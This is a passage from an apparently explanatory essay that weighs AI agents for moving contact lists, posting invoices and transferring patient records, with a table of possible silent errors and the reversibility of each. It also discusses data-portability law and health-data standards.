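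| Existing alternative | Legal right to an export in the EU | Accounting API, but many invoices arrive as PDFs | Shared health-data standard |
| Possible silent error | Wrong phone number | 1.25 instead of 1,250.00 euros | Missing allergy |
| Who might notice | The owner, at the next call | Accounts staff or the supplier | Perhaps nobody before treatment |
| Can it be undone? | Yes, from the original list | Usually, before payment | The record can be corrected, but not the harm |

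Moving a contact list is the example that best supports Marro and Torr's argument. The person wants to leave a service, the agent needs access only once, and the old list can stay in place until the new one is checked. The EU's data protection law, the GDPR, already gives people a right to receive their personal data in a machine-readable format, and an agent can make this right more useful by converting the file for the new service. The main complication is that a contact list also contains other people's names and numbers, which the agent's provider may receive.

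An agent that posts invoices saves work every month, but it keeps its access and keeps reading text from outsiders. The company must maintain the adapter and check for errors for as long as it uses the agent. This can still be worthwhile if the agent creates only drafts and an employee handles the exceptions. The benefit is mostly lower labour costs, so the argument about freeing people from closed platforms barely applies.

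A mistake in a patient's records can injure someone. For example, one hospital's system might leave the allergy field empty when nobody has asked the patient, while another uses an empty field to mean that the patient has no allergies. An agent could copy every field exactly from the first system to the second and still create a dangerous record. The patient may be unable to correct it, especially if unconscious.

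Hospitals also have less need for an agent that guesses. The FHIR standard defines a common format for health data, and the 21st Century Cures Act in the United States has rules against blocking the exchange of health information. Some differences between systems remain, and a language model could help by drafting a converter. Clinicians and programmers could test the converter on invented patient records before the hospital used it, and no model would need to read a real record.
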